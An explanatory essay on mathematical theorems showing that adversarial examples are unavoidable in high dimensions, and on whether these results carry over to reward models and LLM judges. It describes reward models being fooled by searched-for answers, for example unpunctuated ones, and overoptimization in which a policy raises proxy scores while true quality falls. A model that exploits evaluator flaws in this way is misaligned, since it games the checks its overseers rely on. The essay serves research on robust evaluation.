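# Inevitability theorems for adversarial examples and what they imply for fixed evaluators

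## What an adversarial example is and what counts as an evaluator

An adversarial example is an input close to an ordinary one, chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong or changes its answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known case with GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They took a picture of a panda, worked out whether raising or lowering each number in the image file would increase the network's error, and moved each number by 0.007 in that direction. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is too small to see. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to a radiology survey, *Convolutional neural networks*.

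A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, so that training can push the language model towards higher scores. Reward models make mistakes that look related to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model would score above the average ordinary answer and a second would score low. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, then among the top performers on a public leaderboard, gave unexpectedly high scores to some answers with no punctuation. A smaller model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, could give a high score to an answer that repeated the prompt. Human annotators, who did not know which method had produced which answer, disagreed with the Nemotron model's preference in 79% of the pairs they checked.

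According to several theorems, errors like GoogLeNet's are unavoidable in high dimensions for any imperfect classifier, provided the data satisfy certain conditions. Reward models are also imperfect and have high-dimensional inputs, but those similarities alone don't establish that the same proofs cover them. The unpunctuated answer came from a search over whole answers, not from a change of 0.007 to an ordinary one. Whether the image errors are provably unavoidable, and whether the proof extends to the reward model, both depend on definitions that researchers use inconsistently.

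### Distance, measure and expansion

The input space is the set of everything a model could receive. For grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels it consists of all lists of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and 784 is its dimension. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three distances in common use on such a space:

- the number of coordinates changed (for strings of zeros and ones, the Hamming distance);
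- the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any one coordinate.

Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under L0, L2 and L∞. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives distances of 784, 0.28 and 0.01 respectively. "Close" is meant as a stand-in for "a person would still give the same answer", but Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it.

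Goodfellow and colleagues considered why dimension matters in a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If every coordinate shifts by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, then the total over n coordinates moves by εmn. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.1, the total moves by about 0.8 for the small grey image and by about 150 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, even though the maximum distance is 0.01 in both cases. This argument concerns only linear models, and the inevitability theorems are much stronger.

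A toy example illustrates their remaining terms. An office receives forms with three boxes, for a signature, a date and a stamp. Each box is either filled or empty, so there are eight possible forms, which we assume are equally likely. The office counts a form as valid if it has a signature, regardless of the other boxes. A classifier trained on too few forms has learned a stricter rule and accepts only forms with all three boxes filled.

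The *measure* of a set is the probability that a random input falls in it. The signed forms, for example, have measure 4/8. The *error region* is the set of inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the true one. Here it contains the three signed forms that lack a date, a stamp or both, so its measure is 3/8. The *expansion* of a set by a distance b is the set together with every point within b of it. If one box may change, the expansion of the error region contains seven of the eight forms. It excludes only the unsigned form with a date and a stamp, which is two changes away from the error region.

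*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines adversarial risk at distance b as the measure of this expansion, which is the probability that a random input has an error within distance b. In the office example, the risk rises from 3/8 to 7/8 to 1 as b increases. That example is too small to draw conclusions from, because changing one of three boxes changes a third of the form. The theorems concern very high-dimensional spaces where, for some distributions, expanding a small error region by a distance that is short relative to the size of the space makes it cover nearly everything.

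### Three definitions that can disagree

Write x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, h for the classifier's answer and c for the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that authors who all wrote about "adversarial examples" were comparing h(x′) with different things:

- *prediction change*: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed;
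- *error region*: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the altered input;
- *corrupted instance*: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier's answer differs from the correct answer for the original.

For the panda it makes no difference which one a reader picks. In the office it does, as four one-box changes show.

| Original form | Change | Classifier's answer | Correct answer | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
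|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes filled | Remove date | accept → reject | valid → valid | yes | yes | yes |
| All boxes filled | Remove signature | accept → reject | valid → invalid | yes | no | yes |
| Blank | Add signature | reject → reject | invalid → valid | no | yes | no |
| Signed and dated | Add stamp | reject → accept | valid → valid | yes | no | no |

Removing the signature makes the form invalid, so the classifier is right to reject it, but the result still counts as an adversarial example under two of the definitions. Adding a signature to a blank form causes a real mistake, which counts only under the error-region definition. In the last row, the change corrects a mistake but still counts as a prediction change.

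The three definitions also give different measurements of robustness. Averaged over the eight forms, changing the classifier's prediction takes 1.625 box changes, producing a corrupted instance takes 1.125, and reaching the error region takes 0.75. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the general case for rules that accept an input only if every box on some list is filled. If the learned rule lists k boxes, changing its prediction takes k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ changes on average. Reaching an error takes at most one more change than the number of boxes on the shorter of the learned and true lists. So if the learned rule lists 100 boxes and the true rule only 2, the classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change standard, at about 50 changes, even though an error is never more than 3 changes away. They note that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces this mismatch for many target rules.

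The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the correct answer does not change within the permitted distance. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) judge that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition hardly matters in practice.

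The choice of definition matters a great deal for a perfect classifier. If h equals c on the whole input space, the error region is empty and stays empty however far one expands it, so the classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, the condition reduces to c(x′) ≠ c(x), which means only that the correct answer changes somewhere nearby. Such a change need not indicate a weakness in the classifier. For example, a clerk who applied the office's rule flawlessly would have a prediction-change example one box away from every form, since adding or removing the signature changes the correct answer.

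A theorem under which even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples must therefore use the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition. It also requires either that the correct answer changes within the stated distance or that "perfect" covers only inputs the distribution produces, so the classifier can still err on other inputs. Proofs that start from an error region need neither condition, but they don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

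### Reward models, judges and the policies they score

An evaluator is anything that maps an output to a score or a verdict. It can be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a person. A *fixed* evaluator does not change while someone optimizes outputs against it.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the usual method for building a reward model. People read a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one, and a network learns to predict the log odds of their choice. In the version that Bukharin and colleagues use, the predicted probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 means 50%, and 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the answers people preferred score higher. The training objective contains no term for answers that nobody compared, so their scores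 depend on how the network generalizes.

A *judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an output or choose between two. Bukharin and colleagues used two judges, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted a preference only when the judge chose the same answer both times. Their search for answers that fool a third reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, succeeded in 83% of pairs according to the human verdicts, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1, and only 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same answers may also fool the judges.

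The *proxy score*, which the evaluator assigns, can differ from the *true value*, which the designers would assign with full knowledge. Since nobody has full knowledge, experiments replace the true value with a score from a person, another judge or a second "gold" reward model.

Scores don't come with right and wrong labels, so Bukharin and colleagues define an error as a pair of answers that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the gold standard. This applies the error-region definition to pairs of answers instead of single inputs. A judge whose verdict flips after a harmless rewording shows prediction change; one of its two verdicts must be wrong, but the flip alone does not reveal which. The pairwise definition does not require the error to lie near an ordinary input. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", also holds that the input need not come from a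 small perturbation, and adds that the field has no standard definition (Goodfellow, 2018). The theorems, however, do require closeness. For their purposes, the unpunctuated answer is an evaluator error found by search, and it is an adversarial example only if some ordinary answer lies near it.

The model that produces the outputs is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. The *reference policy* is the same model before it is optimized against the evaluator. Training usually maximizes the average proxy score minus a penalty of β times the *KL divergence* from the reference policy. This divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimized policy, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats. If the reference policy produces a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and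 the optimized policy always produces it, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. That figure is the same whether the answer is excellent or gibberish, and whether or not it resembles anything the reference policy usually produces. KL divergence therefore measures something different from the three distances above, and bounding it does not bound them, or vice versa.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler search method that doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If either method continues until the proxy score rises while the true value falls, the result is called *overoptimization*.

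Neither method requires anyone to intend harm, although the word "adversarial" suggests it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) does define adversarial examples by intent, as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. That definition suits computer security but fits less well when one model's training signal comes from another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, discusses this arrangement and notes that the adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps).

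Best-of-n is cruder still. Suppose that one in every hundred of the reference policy's answers has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above any answer without the flaw. A batch of 100 answers then has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed answer, and a batch of 500 has a chance above 99%. Whenever a batch contains one, best-of-n selects it. The selected answer is adversarial even though the procedure only sorted the answers by score.

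## Proofs that a small error region lies near almost every input

To study why accurate image classifiers make mistakes so close to ordinary photographs, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced the photographs with points on two spheres. The spheres have the same centre in 500-dimensional space and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point, equally likely to be on either sphere. The task is to identify the sphere, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre. This setup has exact formulas for the correct answers and for the distribution of inputs, which nobody can write down for photographs.

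The theorem relates two quantities on the inner sphere. One is the error rate μ, which is the measure of the error region. The other is the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, whatever classifier made the errors, the mean distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

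### Why the errors cannot keep their distance

Suppose someone could choose which 1% of the inner sphere contains the errors, and wanted to keep them as far from the other points as possible. The best choice is a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, like the region around a globe's pole. Scattered errors would be closer to the other points, since each fragment would have other points near it on all sides. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a cap has the smallest expansion at every distance among all sets of a given measure.

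The mean distance to the error region is the integral, over all distances b, of the share of points that lie more than b from the region. For a given measure, a cap makes this share as large as possible at every b, so no other error region of that measure has a larger mean distance. The last step is to calculate the mean distance for a cap.

The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√n. In high dimensions each coordinate follows a nearly normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.045 for n = 500. Most of the sphere therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, wherever one puts the pole. For n = 500, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104, where the pole is at height 1. This is a latitude of 6°, whereas a cap covering 1% of a three-dimensional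 globe begins at about 79°.

A point that is s standard deviations above the equator lies about (2.33 − s)/√n from the cap's edge. Since s averages zero, the mean distance is about 2.33/√n, or 0.104. Replacing 2.33 with Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) gives the general formula. (Points already inside the cap are at distance zero, which barely alters the average. The published proof sketch has an extra factor of √2 at this step, but the final formula omits it and matches the distances that Gilmer and colleagues simulated.)

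A distance of 0.10 is short on this sphere. Two random points are typically about 1.41 (√2) apart, and among 10,000 random points the closest pair was 1.25 apart. The outer sphere is 0.3 away. The table gives the largest possible mean distance for several error rates, in 500 dimensions and in 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Error rate on the sphere | 500 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
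|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 | 0.015 |

Greater accuracy increases the distance only slightly. Doubling the 0.104 in the first row would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a roughly 6,000-fold reduction.

The same inequality applies to the region that the classifier gets right. If errors cover 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere, the average distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified point is at most about 0.015. Gilmer and colleagues infer that adversarial examples on this dataset are not a special kind of input. Nearly every error is close to a correctly classified point, so a detector has no signs of tampering to find.

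### How close the errors of trained networks lie

A trained network's errors could lie much closer than the theorem's upper limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors from random starting points, taking small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss and returning to the sphere after each step so that the correct answer never changed. Each search stopped at the first error. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error found was 0.18.

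The mean distance of 0.18 found by the search is shorter than the theorem requires. A cap at that mean distance would cover about 3 points in 100,000 and produce about 300 errors among the 10 million inner-sphere points in the test. With an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the errors could have been 0.23 away on average. The gap is wider if the search missed the nearest errors, because the true mean distance is then below 0.18. The geometry explains why a network with a few errors must have them nearby, but something about this network or its training brought them closer than the geometry requires.

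For less accurate networks, the measured distances are closer to the theoretical limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They measured each network several times during training, as long as its error rate was high enough to estimate from a million random points. The mean distances were all close to the limit, and a few came out slightly above it because of measurement noise. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors once training had gone far enough, though a failed search doesn't prove that there were none. With 100 dimensions, the mean distance settled near 0.7.

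One of the three designs was simple enough to analyse exactly. This "quadratic network" squares its hidden units, and after a rotation of the input its output depends on a sum of the 500 squared coordinates, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. It assigns a point to the inner sphere if this sum is below 1. The squared coordinates themselves add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer sphere, so the network's sum is a weighted average of the coefficients on the inner sphere and 1.69 times such an average on the outer sphere. The network therefore classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1.

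With a fresh sample at every training step, the network reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to a million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). At a random point, every coefficient gets a little weight, so those that are too high offset those that are too low. At a point along a single axis, one coefficient gets all the weight, and the network misclassifies the point if that coefficient is wrong. In 2,000 dimensions, a rule of this type could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

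In another run, the network started as a perfect solution, with every coefficient in range. After 1,000 further steps of ordinary training it had adversarial examples again, although its average loss had continued to fall. The loss measures how confident the network is in the right answers for typical points, so it can improve while rare errors appear elsewhere.

### The general theorem in two steps

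The cap argument doesn't depend on how a network works, and it depends little on the geometry of spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a version for any distribution and any distance metric, using the *concentration function*, α(b). This is the largest measure that can remain uncovered after expanding a set of measure at least one half by b. On the 500-dimensional sphere, a hemisphere leaves the most uncovered, and α(0.104) is about 1%.

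The first step shows that if the error rate μ is greater than α(b₁), then expanding the error region by b₁ covers more than half of all inputs. Suppose instead that the expansion covers half or less, and let S be the set of inputs it leaves out. S has measure at least one half, so expanding S by b₁ leaves at most α(b₁) uncovered. Since α(b₁) is less than μ, the error region can't fit in the uncovered part, so some error lies within b₁ of a point in S. This is a contradiction, because every point in S is farther than b₁ from every error.

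The second step expands the error region from half the space to nearly all of it. Because the already expanded region has measure above one half, the definition of α implies that expanding it by a further b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) of the space uncovered. A random input therefore lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error with probability at least 1 − α(b₂). On the 500-dimensional sphere with a 1% error rate, b₁ and b₂ are each about 0.104, so about 99% of points lie within 0.21 of an error.

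Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof works for any set of undesired inputs, such as all the answers that a reward model overrates. It also requires only an upper bound on α, not an exact isoperimetric inequality, so it applies to many more distributions, though with somewhat longer distances.

For the theorem to mean much, α(b) has to be tiny at short distances. A family of distributions, one for each dimension n, is a *normal Lévy family* if

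α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ in every dimension, when distances are scaled so that two random points are typically about 1 apart. The name comes from Paul Lévy, the first to notice that the sphere has this property. Putting the bound into the two steps shows that all but a share γ of inputs have an error within

(√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n).

(The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one square root, but its proof gives a sum of two square roots.) For a fixed error rate, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Besides the sphere, normal Lévy families include the Gaussian distribution, the solid cube and ball, and any sequence of independent coordinates under a scaled Hamming distance. Under the unscaled Hamming distance, which runs up to n, the corresponding number of changed coordinates is proportional to √n.

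The √n comes from how sets expand, which is easiest to see with uniformly random strings of zeros and ones. According to Diochnos and colleagues, the sets of these strings that expand least are Hamming balls, which contain every string within some number of changes of a central one. Suppose the centre is the string of all ones and n is 1,000. A random string has about 500 ones, with a standard deviation of √n/2, or about 16. A ball with a measure of 1% therefore contains the strings with at least 537 ones. A typical string is 37 changes away from it, and 99% of strings are within 74. Any other error region with a measure of 1% has at least as many strings within a given number of changes.

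### A worked case: sequences of independent tokens

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that an input consists of n tokens, each drawn independently of the others. The vocabulary can be of any size, and different positions may have different distributions. For this case Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. If the error region has measure μ, then its expansion by b token changes has a measure of at least

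1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ.

Let n be 1,000 and μ be 1%. For the expansion to cover 99% of inputs, exp(−b²/1,000) has to be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so b² is 9,210 and b is about 96. For 99% of inputs, changing at most 96 of the 1,000 tokens is therefore enough to reach an error, whatever the evaluator is and wherever its errors lie.

A more elementary argument gives the same figure. Changing one token alters an input's distance to the nearest error by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, a quantity with this property falls b or more below its mean with a probability of at most exp(−2b²/n). The distance is zero on the 1% of inputs that are errors, so its mean is at most 48. The same bound applies to rises above the mean, so at most 1% of inputs are more than 48 + 48 = 96 changes from an error.

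Lowering the evaluator's error rate helps little here too. If it errs on one input in a million, the number of changes that is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs rises from 96 to 136.

### Where the assumptions hold and where they fail

The proofs assume that the error region has nonzero measure and that the input distribution is concentrated. The errors they guarantee count as adversarial examples only if inputs that are close together also have similar meanings.

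The two-spheres result, like other error-region proofs, doesn't cover an optimal classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say it does. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) give a counterexample in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. A rule that assigns a point to the inner sphere if its distance from the centre is at most 1.15 makes no mistakes, even if someone moves each point by less than 0.15.

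A classifier can also be robust without being perfect. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that learns to separate the same two spheres from a modest amount of data. It links every pair of points less than about 1.49 apart. Points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 from one another, so they form one large cluster. A point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from the inner points and 1.84 from the other outer ones, so it remains on its own. Moving a point by up to 0.0375 does not change its group, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is compatible with the theorem. For very small error rates, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is close to √(2 ln(1/μ)), so if μ is e⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant c, the n cancels and the permitted distance is √(2c) in every dimension. The theorem rules out robustness that persists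 as the dimension grows when the error rate falls more slowly than that. Reward models and judges are far less accurate than this exception requires, so for them the assumption that errors are not exponentially rare is the easiest to grant.

The concentration assumption is harder to accept. The figure of 96 assumes that tokens are independent, which is clearly false of real text. After "the United States of", for example, the next token is almost certainly "America". Tokens drawn independently produce gibberish, so the theorem's 99% refers to sequences that are nearly all gibberish. Real documents are such a small share of these sequences that they could all fall within the remaining 1%.

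Dependence between tokens can also make the conclusion false. Suppose that 99% of documents are in English and 1% in French, and that the evaluator misjudges exactly the French ones. Its error rate is 1%, yet a typical English document of 1,000 tokens is hundreds of changes from the nearest error. Independence rules out such cases because no token then gives information about the others. Independence is sufficient for concentration but not necessary. Random orderings of a list also form a Lévy family, even though each position depends on the others. Whether photographs or documents are concentrated enough has to be measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere theorem as probably insufficient by itself to explain practical adversarial examples.

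The spheres are an unusually favourable case for distance, because a step along the inner sphere can't change the correct answer. An error 0.10 away is therefore a mistake about a point with the same label as the original. Hamming distance offers no such guarantee for text, where a single change can reverse the meaning. It counts replacing "now" with "not" as one change, the same as replacing "big" with "large". Altering 96 of a text's 1,000 tokens changes nearly one in ten, which is more than enough to make a sound proof unsound. The evaluator would be wrong about the altered text, but that text might have little in common with the original. Longer texts help only in relative terms, because the bound falls as a share of the text but rises in number of changes. It is 303 changes, or 3%, for 10,000 tokens and about 3,000, or 0.3%, for a million.

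## Proofs that class boundaries lie near almost every input

A classifier that makes no errors has no error region to expand, so the proofs above don't apply to it. But it still divides the input space into classes, and the same geometry applies to those. If a class covers at most half of the space, the other inputs cover at least half, so in a concentrated space a short expansion of them covers nearly everything, including nearly all of the class. Most members of the class therefore lie close to an input that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the labels are correct.

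Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, applied this to the set of all possible images, treating each as equally likely. The result holds for any class that covers no more than half of them, which means every class except possibly one. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, altering about 630 of the 150,528 values can change the label of over 99% of the images in any such class. No general theorem could reduce this to a handful of values, because some classifiers are fairly robust. For example, if a classifier adds up all the values and compares the total with a threshold, at least half of the images in one of its classes keep their label after any 46 values are changed.

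Nearly all possible images look like static, so every real photograph could belong to the 1% that this result doesn't cover. The result for independent tokens has the same weakness. Two other theorems replace the assumption that all images are equally likely with assumptions meant to be closer to real data.

### Images generated from Gaussian noise

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers, called the *latent vector*, into an image. Each number follows the standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, where L is the generator's *Lipschitz constant*.

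The proof works in the latent space, where an exact isoperimetric inequality is available. Among sets of equal Gaussian measure, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) grows the least when expanded by a given distance. A set of measure Φ(a) therefore grows to at least Φ(a + t) when expanded by t. Suppose a class contains half of the images. The other half has measure Φ(0), and expanding it by 2 raises this to at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. At most 2.3% of all latent vectors, or 4.6% of the class, are therefore more than 2 away from the other half. For the other 95% of the class, a latent step of 2 crosses the boundary and moves the image by at most 2L.

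Fawzi and colleagues report "over 80%" because they use a simpler formula, 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−t²/2), which gives 83% at t = 2. The share of images near a boundary grows with the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, the exact formula gives 99.5% within 2L of a boundary.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the length of a typical image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, a typical image has length about √d. With L = 1, the change is then 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The theorem is alarming only if L is much smaller than √d.

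The generator can produce the altered image in this proof, so the theorem does not rely on static or other strange inputs. Allowing arbitrary changes can only bring the boundary closer, but a classifier can limit this effect by replacing each input with the nearest generated image before labelling it. Fawzi and colleagues prove that such a classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as it is to changes within the generator's range. They also show that if the generator's images match the real ones only to within an average distance of δ, the theorem still holds, with the bound on the mean distance to a boundary raised by δ.

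They compared the bound with trained networks, using a generator with 100 latent numbers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of images have a boundary within 10% of the image's length. The corresponding distance for an ordinary network was 0.02% when any change was allowed. For a network trained on adversarial examples, it was 0.2%, or 0.8% when the altered image had to come from the generator. Some of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. But in the latent space, where smoothness doesn't matter, the bound was still 2.4 to 6.4 times the measured distances, so the boundaries of trained networks are closer than the geometry requires, as with the two spheres.

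Smoothness is also the assumption most open to doubt. If a gap separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, a generator that produces both must jump across it, so it has no finite L. Fawzi and colleagues regard a generator with a separate function for each class as non-smooth for this reason. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) models image data with such generators.

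### One perturbation for two classifiers

A further theorem concerns two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images. If no class of either one has a measure above ½ − δ, then a single change of length at most Lt alters both classifiers' answers for at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−t²/2) − 2δ

of the images. For two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, a change of 2L is enough for 73%. The proof looks for a nearby image that neither classifier puts in the original class. Since the two classifiers nearly agree, the set of such images is almost as large as for one classifier alone.

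Two classes can't both have a measure below one half, so the theorem as stated leaves out evaluators that only pass or fail outputs. Fawzi and colleagues include the condition only to simplify the statement, and the Gaussian inequality applies directly to a pass/fail panel. Suppose each member of a panel passes 40% of outputs, and every member passes the same 35% of all outputs. By the inequality, at least 96% of outputs lie within 2L of one that a given member passes, and at least 95% lie within 2L of one that every member passes. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore barely changes the guarantee, whether the panel has three members or thirty. If ten members reached their verdicts independently, they would all pass only about one output in 10,000 and the guarantee would fall to 4%, but evaluators with independent verdicts could not all be accurate.

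The theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but not that a perturbation found by searching against one evaluator will also work on the others. A panel could therefore still catch outputs optimized against a single member. A shared perturbation also need not be a shared mistake. The proof allows the second classifier to be one that always gives the correct answer. The theorem then means that small changes alter the accurate classifier's answer and the correct answer together, which is how a good classifier should behave.

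### The cube and the density peak

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, do without a generator. Their images are points in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, and each class has its own probability density. The theorem depends on the density's highest value, U, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

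1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. The lemma behind it gives −πε², and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the published version as a typo.)

The proof first bounds the volume of the safe region, meaning the points that have the class's label and are more than ε from any point with a different label. It then multiplies that bound by U, because a region of volume v can hold at most Uv of the class's probability. The guarantee can fail at this second step. At ε = 1, the safe region has a volume of at most 1/145, so once U exceeds about 145, all of the class's probability could lie inside it.

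U can exceed 145 even if a class uses nearly the full range of each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a class is spread evenly over 99.8% of each value's range, it occupies 0.998³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, and U is the reciprocal, about 470. The table shows the distance needed to restore a 99% guarantee as the range in use shrinks.

| Share of each value's range in use | U | Distance ε for a 99% guarantee | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
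|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 99.8% | 470 | 1.64 | 8 |
| 99% | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 | 47 |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 26.0 | 120 |

Two random points in this cube are typically 22.6 apart, so the distance guaranteed in the last row is greater than the distance between unrelated images. In the first row, the change per value shrinks towards zero as the resolution, and so the dimension, grows. But if each value uses only 90% of its range, U grows exponentially with the dimension. This cancels the benefit of higher resolution, and the change per value stays at about 47 steps however large the image. Shafahi and colleagues find a similar cancellation when they enlarge images of handwritten digits by repeating pixels. Real photographs are further from uniform than the distribution in any row of the table, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

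In the extreme case, the images lie on a surface with no volume, and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the surface some thickness, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U finite, though it may still be enormous, and the total perturbation then includes the noise.

The theorem also guarantees very little under the maximum distance, the measure by which the panda changed by only 0.007. Suppose a rule classifies images by whether one chosen pixel is brighter than one half. If no value may change by more than 0.007, the only images that can change class are those whose chosen pixel is within 0.007 of one half, which make up 1.4% of a uniform distribution. A general guarantee must hold for such rules too, so it can't establish that most images have a nearby boundary under this distance, whatever the dimension.

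### Limits from optimal transport

Suppose a classification task has two equally common classes, and inputs from one class are paired with inputs from the other. If the two inputs in a pair are within ε of each other, no classifier can protect both from an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε. The attacker can move the first input onto the second, so whichever label the classifier gives the second, it will get one of the two wrong. If such pairs cover a share m of each class, every classifier under attack errs on at least m/2 of all inputs. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) builds on a result by Bhagoji and colleagues that already covers attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels.

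If the best pairing of members of different classes has an average distance of W, the error rate under attack is at least ½(1 − W/ε). An attacker with ε = 2W can force any classifier to err at least 25% of the time, even one that is perfect on unaltered inputs. The bound holds in any dimension and requires no assumption about density, but it is informative only when ε exceeds W. Dohmatob describes a way to compute the best pairing from samples, though the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension.

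### Boundaries where the correct answer changes too

These theorems hold for every classifier, including one that always agrees with people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who either labels each image or leaves it unlabelled. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images cover at most half of the space, and most of them are a small change away from an image that the person would not label. A change counts as small if it alters few pixels, even if it is easy to see. For example, a line drawing of a parachute alters few pixels of a photograph but adds an object that anyone can see. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human judgement ought not to be robust to every small perturbation.

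Fawzi and colleagues argue that either small perturbations change people's answers too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. A generator with 100 latent dimensions is still compatible with human robustness, because the guaranteed distances to a class boundary are large enough for a person to notice.

A boundary theorem alone can't prove that a classifier makes a mistake, because wherever the theorem's assumptions hold, the correct answer also changes within the same distance as the classifier's. Proving a mistake requires the error region used in the earlier proofs, which lies between the classifier's boundary and the correct one.

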